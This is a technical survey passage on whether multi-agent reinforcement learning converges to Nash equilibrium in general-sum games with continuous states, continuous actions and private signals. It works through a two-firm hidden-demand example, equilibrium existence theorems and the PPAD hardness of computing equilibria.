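# Convergence to Nash equilibrium in general-sum multi-agent reinforcement learning with continuous states, continuous actions and partial observability

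## The games, the equilibrium and what a convergence guarantee promises

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour to raise its own reward. A single learner faces a fixed problem and looks for the behaviour that earns the most, but when several agents learn at once, the best behaviour for each depends on what the others do and can change as they learn. Researchers therefore take their goal from game theory and ask whether learning leads to a Nash equilibrium, a profile of strategies (one per agent, chosen independently) from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone.

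Whether learning converges to a Nash equilibrium depends heavily on the game. In many applications, the agents' interests neither coincide nor exactly oppose each other, positions and forces vary continuously, and each agent sees only part of the situation. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) gives the examples of poker, where players cannot see their opponents' cards, and robots with first-person cameras, which have to cope with noise and occlusion. Convergence theorems exist for many simpler classes of game, but "converges" means different things in different theorems.

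### From one-shot games to partially observable Markov games

In a one-shot game, each of $n$ players picks a strategy without seeing the others' choices. Player $i$ has a strategy set $X_i$ and a payoff function $u_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ that depends on every player's strategy. Players may also randomise using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over $X_i$, and the payoff is then an expected payoff. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (Kroupa and Votroubek, 2021) calls a game continuous when the sets $X_i$ are compact (closed and bounded) subsets of Euclidean space and the payoff functions are continuous. A mixed strategy in such a game can spread its probability over infinitely many points.

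A Markov game, which older papers call a stochastic game, adds time and a state. It consists of

$$\big(n,\; S,\; (A_i),\; P,\; (r_i),\; \gamma,\; \mu\big).$$

The game has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A_i$ for each player $i$. In each period, all players see the state $s$ and then act simultaneously. Player $i$ receives the reward $r_i(s,a)$, where $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ is the joint action, and the next state is drawn from the distribution $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$. The first state is drawn from $\mu$, and the discount factor $\gamma<1$ makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, not on the period or the history.

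In a partially observable Markov game (POMG) the players no longer see the state. Each player $i$ gets a private signal $o_i$ from a set $O_i$, and a distribution $Z(\cdot\mid s)$ links the signals to the state. By period $t$ player $i$ has accumulated the history

$$h_{i,t}=(o_{i,0},a_{i,0},o_{i,1},a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,t-1},o_{i,t}),$$

and a policy $\pi_i$ maps each such history to a probability distribution over $A_i$. When the players use the profile $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$, player $i$'s value is

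$$V_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Many papers replace discounting with a fixed number of periods $H$. This usually makes little difference. *A Gentle Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2024) notes that a horizon of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ brings the two versions within order $\varepsilon$ of each other if policies can depend on the current period.

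A POMG is also a one-shot game in which each player picks a whole policy before play starts and the payoffs are the values $V_i(\pi)$. A theorem about one-shot games therefore applies to POMGs if its assumptions still hold when a strategy is a function on all possible histories instead of a point in an interval.

### Two firms and a hidden demand level

A small example has all the difficult features at once. Two firms sell the same product. The demand level $s_t$ lies in $[0,1]$ and neither firm sees it. Each firm chooses an output $a_{i,t}\in[0,1]$, the market price is $2+s_t-a_{1,t}-a_{2,t}$, and each firm earns its own output times the price:

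$$r_i(s,a)=a_i\,(2+s-a_1-a_2).$$

Next period's demand level $s'$ has the density

$$p(s'\mid s,a)=1+\Big(s-\frac{a_1+a_2}{2}\Big)\Big(s'-\frac12\Big)\quad\text{on }[0,1].$$

High demand today makes high demand tomorrow somewhat more likely, while each extra unit of total output lowers tomorrow's expected demand by $1/24$. Given demand $s$, firm $i$'s signal $o_i\in[0,1]$ has density $1+3(s-\frac12)(o_i-\frac12)$ and is independent of the other firm's signal. The signal tends to be high when demand is high, but it never reveals demand exactly.

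Under the profit formula, one firm's gain is not its rival's loss and the two do not share a payoff, so the game is general-sum. The demand level is the continuous state, the outputs are the continuous actions, and the private signals are the partial observations. Total output changes demand, so the game is not a series of separate one-shot games. After $t$ periods, a firm's history is a point in a cube of dimension $2t+1$, and a policy must specify what to do at every such point.

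A firm that saw its profit could infer the price and so learn something about demand and its rival's output. So in the example, policies respond only to signals and past outputs. Liu and colleagues instead make each reward a function of the player's own observation, so that the reward reveals nothing more.

Economists have studied richer versions of this market. *Learning about Common and Private Values in Oligopoly* (Bernhardt and Taub, 2014) models a duopoly with demand and cost shocks, private observations and noisy price signals. In *Dynamic Oligopoly with Incomplete Information* (Bonatti, Cisternas and Toikka, 2017), firms know their own costs and see only a market price disturbed by hidden demand shocks. *On the existence of Bayesian Cournot equilibrium* (Einy, Haimanko and colleagues, 2009) shows that such games may not have even the simplest kind of equilibrium, one in pure (non-random)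 strategies, when firms are unsure of demand and costs.

### Equilibrium, regret and coarse correlation

Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except player $i$. A best response to $\pi_{-i}$ is a policy that maximises player $i$'s value while the others stay put. The regret of player $i$ at the profile $\pi$ is the most that the player could gain by deviating alone:

$$\rho_i(\pi)=\sup_{\pi_i'}V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi).$$

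A profile of independent policies is a Nash equilibrium when every $\rho_i(\pi)$ is zero, and an ε-Nash equilibrium when each is at most $\varepsilon$. The sum $\sum_i\rho_i(\pi)$ is called NashConv.

If demand is fixed at a known $s=0.5$ and the firms play once, each produces $2.5/3\approx0.83$ in equilibrium and earns about $0.69$. If both cut output to $0.625$, each earns $0.78$, but either firm could then earn $0.88$ by raising its own output to $0.94$. At this lower-output profile, each firm's regret is about $0.098$ and NashConv is about $0.195$, so the profile is only an ε-Nash equilibrium with $\varepsilon\approx0.098$.

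A small $\varepsilon$ limits how much a player can gain by deviating alone, but it doesn't guarantee payoffs close to those of a Nash equilibrium. Take a two-by-two game in which (up, left) gives both players 50, (up, right) gives both 0, (down, right) gives both 1, and (down, left) gives the row player 1 and the column player 1.1. The only Nash equilibrium is (up, left). Yet (down, right) is a 0.1-Nash equilibrium, because the column player would gain only 0.1 by switching to left and the row player would lose by switching to up. Each player gets 1 there, a fiftieth of the payoff at (up, left).

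Regret is hard to measure because its definition contains a maximum over all policies. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that in large games, researchers can only train an approximate best response. The gain it achieves is a lower bound on the true regret, so failing to find a profitable deviation does not prove that none exists.

Nash equilibrium requires the players to randomise independently, but a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) does not. A CCE is a joint distribution over play, possibly coordinated by a random signal that all players share, from which no player gains by committing in advance to a fixed alternative. Liu and colleagues define both equilibria with the same inequality, and add only that a Nash equilibrium must be a product of independent policies. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou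 and Piliouras, 2017) points out that some CCEs put all their probability on strictly dominated strategies, meaning strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. A theorem about convergence to CCE therefore guarantees much less than a theorem about convergence to Nash.

Papers also differ in the starting states from which they measure regret. For infinite-horizon games, Zhang requires regret to be small from every state, while others average it over a fixed initial distribution. *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions* (2026), which studies games with unbounded states, defines one version of the condition for all starting states and another for only those in a compact region. In a POMG the players never see the state, so the natural choice is the initial distribution $\mu$.

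### Zero-sum, identical-reward and potential games

Most convergence theorems assume a special relation among the rewards. In a two-player zero-sum game the rewards always add to zero. In an identical-reward game every player receives the same reward. A potential game generalises the identical-reward case: there is one function $\Phi$ of the profile such that

$$\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi)=V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi)$$

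for every player and every unilateral change. Selfish improvement by anyone then raises the same quantity, which gives learning something to climb. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, carried this condition over to Markov games and found that it behaves unexpectedly there. A Markov game can have a potential game at every state and still have no overall potential. Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain states at which the players' interests are directly opposed.

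The two firms' game has the first of these problems. With demand held fixed, the one-shot game has the potential $\Phi=(2+s)(a_1+a_2)-a_1^2-a_2^2-a_1a_2$. When demand moves, the game has no potential, even if the firms can only use policies that fix outputs in advance, so theorems for potential games do not cover it. If a potential existed, the effect of firm 2's output tomorrow on firm 1's gain from producing more today would equal the effect of firm 1's output today on firm 2's gain from producing more tomorrow, because both would be the same mixed second derivative of that potential. The first effect is zero, because an extra unit from firm 2 tomorrow lowers tomorrow's price by the same amount whatever firm 1 did today. The second is $-\gamma/24$, because an extra unit from firm 1 today lowers the demand that firm 2 will meet tomorrow.

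*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming decoupled dynamics, in which each player's actions affect only that player's own part of the state. Under this assumption, a potential at each step implies a potential for the whole game. The assumption does not hold for two firms in the same market, because each firm's actions also affect the other's state.

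### How average play can converge while actual play cycles

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins one unit if the coins match and player 2 wins one unit if they differ. The game is zero-sum, and in its only Nash equilibrium each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability (*No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, 2020, appendix).

Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' probabilities of heads, and let both learn by a standard rule, the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights: the logarithm of an action's probability grows at a rate equal to that action's payoff minus the player's current average payoff. This gives

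$$\dot x=2x(1-x)(2y-1),\qquad \dot y=-2y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

Differentiating shows that the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ stays constant during play. It equals $0.0625$ at the equilibrium but $0.0081$ if both players start at $0.9$, so play from that start circles the equilibrium and never reaches it. NashConv in this game is $|2x-1|+|2y-1|$, which never falls below about $0.93$ on that orbit.

The time-averaged strategies, by contrast, approach equilibrium in a zero-sum game. Integrating the learning rule over time shows that an action's cumulative advantage over actual play equals the change in the logarithm of its probability. A probability cannot exceed one, so from a starting value of $0.1$ the cumulative advantage can never exceed $\ln 10$. After time $t$, neither player could have done better on average by more than $\ln(10)/t$ with any fixed action. The two players' payoffs cancel in a zero-sum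 game, so adding the two bounds shows that the NashConv of the time-averaged strategies is at most $2\ln(10)/t$, which is below $0.005$ by $t=1000$.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that this cycling occurs for a family of regularised learning rules. In any zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The convergence of the averages to Nash equilibrium depends on the payoffs being zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the same argument shows only that the empirical distribution of joint play approaches the set of CCEs.

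### Reading a convergence guarantee

Suppose that a learning method produces profiles $\pi^1,\pi^2,\dots,\pi^T$. The main guarantees in the literature are these:

| Guarantee | What the theorem bounds or shows |
|---|---|
| Last iterate | NashConv of $\pi^T$ becomes small |
| Random iterate | The mean NashConv of $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^T$ becomes small |
| Best iterate | The smallest NashConv among $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^T$ becomes small |
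| Time average | NashConv of the averaged strategies becomes small |
| Accumulation points | Every limit of a subsequence is an equilibrium |

The first three run from strongest to weakest. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, showed that they differ even in two-by-two zero-sum games. They studied optimistic multiplicative weights, a variant of the rule above that counts the latest loss twice. On games with a fully mixed equilibrium, its best iterate improves at least as fast as $T^{-1/6}$, while its mean NashConv can shrink no faster than $1/\log T$. Earlier work had shown that no common rate holds for its last iterate. With a best-iterate guarantee, the user must still find the good profile among the $T$ candidates. Cai and colleagues also note that time averaging is not possible in some nonconvex applications.

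Although optimistic multiplicative weights has no common rate across games, it does converge in the last iterate on each game with a fully mixed equilibrium. The bound depends on the smallest probability $\delta$ that the equilibrium assigns to any action, and it grows to infinity as $\delta$ approaches zero. Cai and colleagues call a rate uniform when one bound serves all games of a given size, and universal when the bound may depend on the game in this way. Because of this dependence, a universal rate can be useless to someone who does not know the game.

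The double oracle method repeatedly solves a small finite game, then adds to that game each player's best response to the solution. Kroupa and Votroubek prove that in a continuous game, if the method never stops, every accumulation point of its profiles is an equilibrium. Because the mixed strategies of a continuous game form a compact set, the distance from the profiles to the set of equilibria tends to zero. The profiles may still jump between distant equilibria forever, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence. With a tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, the method stops after finitely many steps, but the theorem does not bound their number.

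Some guarantees hold only when learning starts near an equilibrium. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) studies general-sum Markov games with finitely many states and actions. If an equilibrium satisfies a second-order stability condition and learning starts close enough to it, the policies the players actually use converge to it with high probability, and their squared distance from it falls like $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ episodes. The theorem does not cover learning that starts far away, and some games, such as matching pennies, have no equilibrium that satisfies the condition.

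Convergence theorems also differ in what they assume the learner has access to. Kroupa and Votroubek assume an oracle, a subroutine that returns an exact, globally best response. Leonardos and colleagues show how much difference access to exact gradients makes to their bounds for Markov potential games. Players who know their exact gradients reach an ε-Nash equilibrium within order $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations, while players who estimate gradients from sampled play need order $1/\varepsilon^6$. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller therefore multiplies the first bound by a hundred and the second by a million. A method that needs few samples may still need a lot of computation. The method of Liu and colleagues learns approximate equilibria of certain finite POMGs from a number of samples polynomial in the relevant parameters, but it calls an equilibrium-finding subroutine whose running time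 they leave out of the analysis, and computing equilibria is hard even in finite one-shot games.

Finally, a profile can be an equilibrium within a restricted class of policies but not among all policies. This rarely matters in a fully observed Markov game. If the opponents use stationary policies, the remaining player faces an ordinary single-agent problem and, as Zhang notes, has a stationary best response. Under partial observation, the best response may depend on the entire history. A profile of policies that use only the last $m$ signals and actions could therefore be an equilibrium among such policies even though a player could gain by switching to a policy with a longer memory. For this reason, Jordan and Kamgarpour search among finite-window policies but prove their ε-Nash guarantee against every history-dependent deviation. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially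 Observable Markov Games* (2026) translates an equilibrium of a truncated finite game back to the original POMG and likewise bounds the gain from any unilateral deviation there.

### The four demands

A convergence theorem that covered the two firms would have to meet four demands together.

1. General-sum: it may not assume that the rewards cancel, coincide or derive from a potential.
2. Continuous state: demand can take any value in an interval, so the proof may not count states.
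3. Continuous action: each output can take any value in an interval, so neither a best response nor an equilibrium comes from listing the options.
4. Partial observation: each firm acts on its own noisy history, and the equilibrium must hold against deviations that use all of that history.

Existing theorems partly meet these demands. The double oracle theorem of Kroupa and Votroubek covers general-sum games with continuous actions but no state. *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions* allows general-sum rewards and a continuous state, but assumes that every player sees the state. Jordan and Kamgarpour allow private signals, but assume that the states, actions and signals are finite and that the rewards have a potential.

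## Whether an equilibrium exists in continuous and partially observed games

A learning method cannot converge to an equilibrium that does not exist. Finite games always have an equilibrium, but in games with a continuum of states or private signals, existence depends on the kind of equilibrium and on how probability is distributed over that continuum.

### One-shot games and finitely many states

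Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. An equilibrium is a profile in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so it is a fixed point of the map from profiles to best responses. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point if the set of profiles is compact and convex, each set of best responses is nonempty and convex, and the limit of best responses to a convergent sequence of profiles is a best response to the limit of those profiles. In a finite game, the sets of best responses are convex because a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, so any mixture of two best responses is also a best response.

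Glicksberg extended the theorem to continuous games in 1952. In Kroupa and Votroubek's account, the extension works because every sequence of mixed strategies on a compact set has a weakly convergent subsequence, and expected payoffs converge along it. Weak convergence means that the average of every continuous function converges, so a firm that always produces 0.831 counts as close to one that always produces 0.83. Without compactness, an equilibrium may not exist. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins a prize of 1 (a tie splits it), at least one player expects to win no more than half the prize, but could expect nearly all of it by naming a large enough number. The game therefore has no $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium for any $\varepsilon$ below one half.

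In 1964 Fink proved that a discounted Markov game with finitely many states has an equilibrium in stationary policies. Against fixed stationary opponents, a stationary policy is optimal exactly when it uses only optimal actions at every state. The optimal policies therefore form a convex set, even though a player's value is not a concave function of its policy. The proof's other conditions hold because the states are finite, which makes a policy a finite list of probability distributions, and values vary continuously with that list. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives a proof that needs only Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which is simpler than the one Fink used. The proof uses a map that moves each player's policy a small step along the gradient of that player's value, then projects the result back onto the set of policies. If the initial distribution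 reaches every state, a policy that this map leaves unchanged is a best response, so the map's fixed points are the Nash equilibria.

Later work extended Fink's result to countably many states and compact action sets. The difficulties begin with a continuum.

### Why averaging over a continuum of states breaks the argument

Suppose two players see a state $s$, drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, and each chooses A or B. If both choose A, the payoffs are 2 and 1. If both choose B, they are 1 and 2, and if the choices differ, both players get nothing. For every $k$, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose A when the $k$-th binary digit of $s$ is 0 and B when it is 1. The players always coordinate, and each averages 1.5.

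As $k$ grows, A and B alternate over ever shorter intervals of states. Each player chooses A half the time over any fixed interval, but the policies do not converge at individual states. The only possible limit is therefore to mix equally at every state. If both players do this independently, they coordinate only half the time and receive an average payoff of 0.75. Player 1 could then get 1 by always choosing A. The sequence of equilibria therefore converges, only in this averaged sense, to a profile that is not an equilibrium.

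The usual proof for Markov games works with values and runs into the same trouble. Fix a guess $v$ for the players' future values. At each state $s$ the players then face a one-shot game with payoffs

$$r_i(s,a)+\gamma\int_S v_i(s')\,P(ds'\mid s,a).$$

Let $E_v(s)$ be the set of equilibrium payoff vectors of this game. A stationary equilibrium corresponds to a function $v$ with $v(s)\in E_v(s)$ at every state. But $E_v(s)$ is usually not convex. In the game with A and B, it consists of $(2,1)$, $(1,2)$ and, from the mixed equilibrium, $(2/3,2/3)$. Functions that alternate faster and faster between the first two points converge on average to $(1.5,1.5)$, which is not in the set. *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (He and Sun, 2013) explains that the convexity and the limit property required by the fixed-point theorem therefore both fail.

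One remedy is to let the players observe a fresh public random number each period. They use it to choose which one-shot equilibrium to play, so they can attain any average of equilibrium payoffs. With $m$ players, a choice among $m+1$ one-shot equilibria at each state is enough. The result is a stationary correlated equilibrium, but not in general a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because the shared number correlates the players' choices. In *N-Person Stochastic Games*, Nowak gives the full proof of this theorem, which he found with Raghavan.

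### Approximate equilibria under absolute continuity

Nowak's proof with public signals assumes that transitions are absolutely continuous with respect to one fixed probability measure $\nu$ on the states. This means that any set of states with probability zero under $\nu$ also has probability zero next period, whatever the current state and actions. Each next-state distribution therefore has a density with respect to $\nu$. The value functions in the proof converge only on average, but these densities make the expected future values converge at each state and action.

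The same condition yields approximate equilibria without any public signal. In 1985 Nowak proved that a discounted game has a stationary ε-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon>0$ if the action sets are compact, the rewards are bounded and continuous in the actions, and the transition density $b(s,a,s')$ is continuous in the actions and satisfies

$$\int_S \sup_a b(s,a,s')\,\nu(ds')<\infty\quad\text{for every } s.$$

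*On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2022) removed the last condition. It requires only that the next-state distribution vary continuously with the actions in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

These proofs sort the states into countably many groups with nearly the same rewards and transitions, solve the game in which each group is a single state, and have the players use each group's solution in all of its states. The sorting is possible because the transitions have densities, and any density can be approximated arbitrarily closely by one from a fixed countable set. If the next state is a deterministic function of the current one, the transition distributions for two different next states are at total variation distance one,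 however close those states are, so uncountably many groups may be necessary.

Random noise often provides the density. *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions* verifies Nowak's conditions when the next state is a continuous function of the current state and actions plus Gaussian noise, and builds its learning algorithm on the resulting ε-equilibria. *Existence of ǫ-Nash Equilibria in Nonzero-Sum Borel Stochastic Games* (Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel, 2024) also obtains approximate Markov and stationary equilibria under mild regularity conditions, using a quantised version of the game.

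### Games with no stationary equilibrium

The restriction to ε-equilibria is partly necessary because some games have no exact stationary equilibrium. *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* (Levy, 2013) constructs a game with finitely many players and actions, deterministic transitions and a continuum of states that does not even have a stationary ε-equilibrium for small $\varepsilon$.

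A state in Levy's game contains an infinite sequence of plus and minus ones, and only one player's action matters at a time. Each move either ends the game or deletes the first entry of the sequence and passes the turn to the next player. If the first entry is plus one, the current player wants to match the next player's action, and if it is minus one, to mismatch it. Every sequence has two possible predecessors, one for each deleted entry. Levy chose the payoffs so that, whatever the next player does, the current player strictly prefers one action in at least one of the two predecessors. A stationary equilibrium would need a measurable rule that respects all these preferences at once, and no such rule exists. (A measurable rule is one regular enough for expected payoffs to be defined.)

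Small changes to the payoffs, the discount factor or the transitions do not restore even approximate stationary equilibria. This is consistent with Nowak's theorem because Levy measures changes in transitions by total variation. Replacing a deterministic transition with one that has a density is the largest possible change in total variation, however narrow the noise.

A second example in Levy's paper was meant to show that exact stationary equilibria can fail to exist under absolute continuity. McLennan found an error in it, and Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"*, replaced it with a new game by Levy. The game has eight players and states in $[0,1]$. From state $t$, play continues with probability at most $1/16$ to a state drawn uniformly from $[t,1]$, and otherwise ends at state 1, where all payoffs are zero. The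 payoffs can be continuous, and the game has no stationary equilibrium at any positive discount factor.

In the proof, let $W(t)$ be the integral of the pair of future values of two players, C and D, over the states from $t$ to 1, so that $W(1)=(0,0)$. Two other players respond to the direction of $W(t)$ relative to axes that rotate erratically with $t$, like the path of a Brownian motion. Because $W$ is differentiable at almost every state and the rotation is not, these two players are almost never indifferent when $W(t)$ is nonzero. Their choices then select a one-shot game whose equilibrium makes $W$ grow in size as $t$ increases. But $W(1)$ is zero, so $W$ would have to be zero everywhere, which is impossible because C and D never both have value zero before the end.

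This construction depends on the gap in $E_v(s)$. No equilibrium of the underlying one-shot game gives C and D zero each, although an average of equilibria does. With a public random number, the players could reach that average, and the contradiction would disappear.

Neither example rules out Nash equilibrium altogether. Mertens and Parthasarathy had proved that discounted games with full observation have equilibria in strategies that may depend on the past, provided that transitions vary continuously with the actions in total variation. This condition always holds when the action sets are finite. Levy's first game has no approximate equilibrium in stationary policies and no subgame-perfect equilibrium in policies that depend only on the state and the date. Levy and McLennan's game rules out only exact stationary equilibria. The restriction to stationary policies matters for learning because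 many methods train a policy that takes only the current state as input. In games like Levy's first one, such a method cannot converge to an equilibrium, even though one exists.

### Conditions that restore a stationary equilibrium

He and Sun (2017) found a condition under which the players need no public random number because part of the state can replace it. Suppose the next state is a pair $(h,r)$, where the distribution of $h$ may depend on today's state and actions, and $r$ is continuous noise whose distribution does not. Players choosing today care about future values only after averaging over $r$. Tomorrow they can therefore use $r$ to randomize among one-shot equilibria, and this leaves today's incentives unchanged as long as the averages stay the same.

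The general condition is that the transition density has the form

$$q(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{J} q_j(s',s,a)\,\rho_j(s'),$$

with finitely many nonnegative terms. Each $q_j$ may depend on $s'$ only through some coarser information about it, such as the component $h$. This coarser information must never reveal the whole state, not even within a smaller event of positive probability. He and Sun call this a decomposable coarser transition kernel and prove that every such discounted game has an exact stationary equilibrium. The proof first solves the problem with the gaps filled in. It then replaces each averaged payoff by a payoff from a true one-shot equilibrium, chosen so that the averages given the coarser information, weighted by each $\rho_j$, do not change.

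Levy and McLennan's game fails the condition. The density of a uniform draw from $[t,1]$ jumps at $t$, so the densities for different values of $t$ together distinguish every point of the interval, and no unused detail of the state remains to serve as a coin flip. He and Sun also show that their replacement step can fail if the sum has infinitely many terms. Their condition is therefore tight for this method of proof, though a game that violates it may still have a stationary equilibrium.

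Other conditions restrict the one-shot games instead. *Corrigendum Discounted Stochastic Games, the 3M Property and Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria* (2023) argues that the circular sets of equilibrium payoffs that the known counterexamples rely on cannot arise in convex games with an atomless dominating measure.

### Private continuous signals

Under partial observation, the players no longer condition their actions on the same variable. The simplest case is a Bayesian game, in which chance draws a signal for each player, each player sees only its own signal, and all act once. Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that such a game has an equilibrium if action sets are compact, payoffs are suitably continuous and information is absolutely continuous. The last condition means that the joint distribution of the signals and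 any hidden state has a density with respect to the product of its marginals, which is the distribution in which each component keeps its own probabilities but all are independent.

Milgrom and Weber describe a strategy by the joint distribution of the player's signal and action. These distributions form a compact convex set, and the density makes expected payoffs continuous on it, so Glicksberg's argument applies. For example, if the players in the game with A and B follow the digit rule using independent private signals instead of a common state, they coordinate half the time for every $k$. They also coordinate half the time when both mix equally, so payoffs no longer jump in the limit.

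The signals of the two firms behave almost as well. If initial demand is uniform, the joint density of the firms' first signals is

$$1+\tfrac34\big(o_1-\tfrac12\big)\big(o_2-\tfrac12\big).$$

Players who used these signals would coordinate with probability 0.523 on the first digit, 0.506 on the second and 0.501 on the third. When two signals have a joint density, their coarse features can be correlated, but the correlation fades in ever finer digits. If both players see exactly the same signal, every digit matches. The joint distribution then has no such density, because it lies on the diagonal, which has probability zero when the signals are independent.

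Without absolute continuity of information, a measurable equilibrium can fail to exist. In *Games of Incomplete Information, Ergodic Theory, and the Measurability of Equilibria*, Simon (2003) constructed a three-player game with two actions per player on the space of doubly infinite sequences of coin flips. After seeing its signal, each player considers only finitely many sequences possible. The game has equilibria if one accepts the axiom of choice, but none of them is measurable. This result does not rule out approximate measurable equilibria.

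*A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria* (Hellman, 2014) closed that gap for one definition of approximate equilibrium, using techniques from Levy's stochastic game. Hellman's game has two players with two actions each. For small enough $\varepsilon$, no measurable profile keeps the possible gain from deviating below $\varepsilon$ after almost every signal. Regret as defined for a POMG is a weaker criterion because it averages over signals before play starts, so a profile can have small average regret and still leave a large gain after rare signals. *A Bayesian Game without ε-Equilibria* (Simon and Tomkowicz, 2018) then gave a three-player game with no measurable ε-equilibrium for small $\varepsilon$ even in the averaged sense. A Bayesian game is a POMG that lasts one period, so a POMG with compact spaces need not have even an approximate Nash equilibrium.

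Games with several stages add a further difficulty, because others may later observe a player's action. Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games With Infinite Sets of Signals and Actions*, studied games with finitely many stages. They require strategies to be nearly optimal after every signal event of positive probability, and also when small random perturbations make otherwise impossible events possible. They prove that such equilibria exist in what they call regular projective games. In these games each signal reveals some of the coordinates that chance and the players have chosen so far, the sets of possible values are compact, payoffs are continuous, and chance moves have continuous densities with respect to a product measure.

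Myerson and Reny prove that some distribution over outcomes is a limit of such ε-equilibria, but possibly no strategy profile produces that limit. For example, if two players both see the same continuous coordinate, they can coordinate on its finer and finer digits as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In the limit the outcomes are still coordinated, but there is no digit left for the players to coordinate on. The theorem still guarantees an ε-equilibrium for every positive $\varepsilon$.

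### What the two firms' game satisfies

If both firms could see demand, their game would meet every condition above for a stationary equilibrium. Write $c=s-(a_1+a_2)/2$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$. The density of next period's demand is then

$$p(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{1+c}{2}\Big(\frac12+s'\Big)+\frac{1-c}{2}\Big(\frac32-s'\Big).$$

This is a mixture of two fixed densities whose weights depend only on today's demand and outputs. It satisfies He and Sun's condition with no coarser information, so the game has an exact stationary equilibrium. It also satisfies Nowak's conditions, since the density never exceeds 1.5.

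In the actual game demand is hidden, and a multi-period version of Milgrom and Weber's argument shows that an exact Nash equilibrium exists. Pretend that each firm's signals are uniform and independent of everything before them, and move the true probabilities into the payoff as a weight. A policy of firm $i$ then corresponds to a distribution $\nu_i$ over its own signals and outputs, and the firm's expected discounted profit through period $T$ takes the form

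$$\int\!\!\int G_i^T(o_1,a_1,o_2,a_2)\,d\nu_1\,d\nu_2.$$

$o_i$ and $a_i$ stand for firm $i$'s whole sequences of signals and outputs. The function $G_i^T$ is total discounted profit times the signal densities, averaged over the hidden path of demand. It is continuous because the signal and demand densities are. The possible distributions $\nu_i$ form a compact convex set, and profit is linear in each $\nu_i$. Profit per period lies between 0 and 2, so the periods after $T$ add at most $2\gamma^{T+1}/(1-\gamma)$, and total profit over the infinite horizon is also continuous. Glicksberg's argument then gives an equilibrium in which no firm gains by deviating, even to a strategy that uses the whole history.

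The equilibrium policies may be random and depend on the whole history, and the proof gives no way to compute them. The proof does not use the absolute continuity of transitions, so demand could follow a deterministic continuous rule as long as the firms' signals stayed noisy and separate.

The proof would fail if the firms could see their profits, because both could then infer the market price and would know the same continuous number. If they instead saw a common price report with continuous random noise, information would still not be absolutely continuous, but Myerson and Reny's theorem would guarantee an ε-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon>0$ in the game with finitely many periods.

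## Why general-sum payoffs block convergence even in finite games

Much of the difficulty of finding an equilibrium comes from the payoffs alone, though continuous states and hidden information add to it. This difficulty remains when states and actions are finite and every player sees everything, even in a one-shot game with a small payoff table.

### The cost of computing an equilibrium

Linear programming solves a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of its payoff table. In a two-player general-sum game, a computer can find an exact equilibrium by trial and error. It picks a set of actions for each player to use with positive probability, solves the linear equations that make each player indifferent among the actions in their set, and checks that no other action does better. With 10 actions per player there are about a million pairs of sets to try, and with 50 there are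 about $10^{30}$. More efficient methods exist, but every known one takes exponential time on some games.

The complexity class PPAD captures this difficulty. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, describes it as a class of problems in which a combinatorial principle guarantees a solution. Take a finite directed graph in which every node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. If some node has an arrow out but none in, a path starts there and must end somewhere. A PPAD problem asks for such an end, but specifies the graph by a short program that computes any given node's neighbours rather than by a list of nodes. A program with $n$ input bits can describe a graph with $2^n$ nodes, so following the path can take exponentially long. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, which means that it belongs to the class and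 that every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium would therefore give one for every problem in PPAD.

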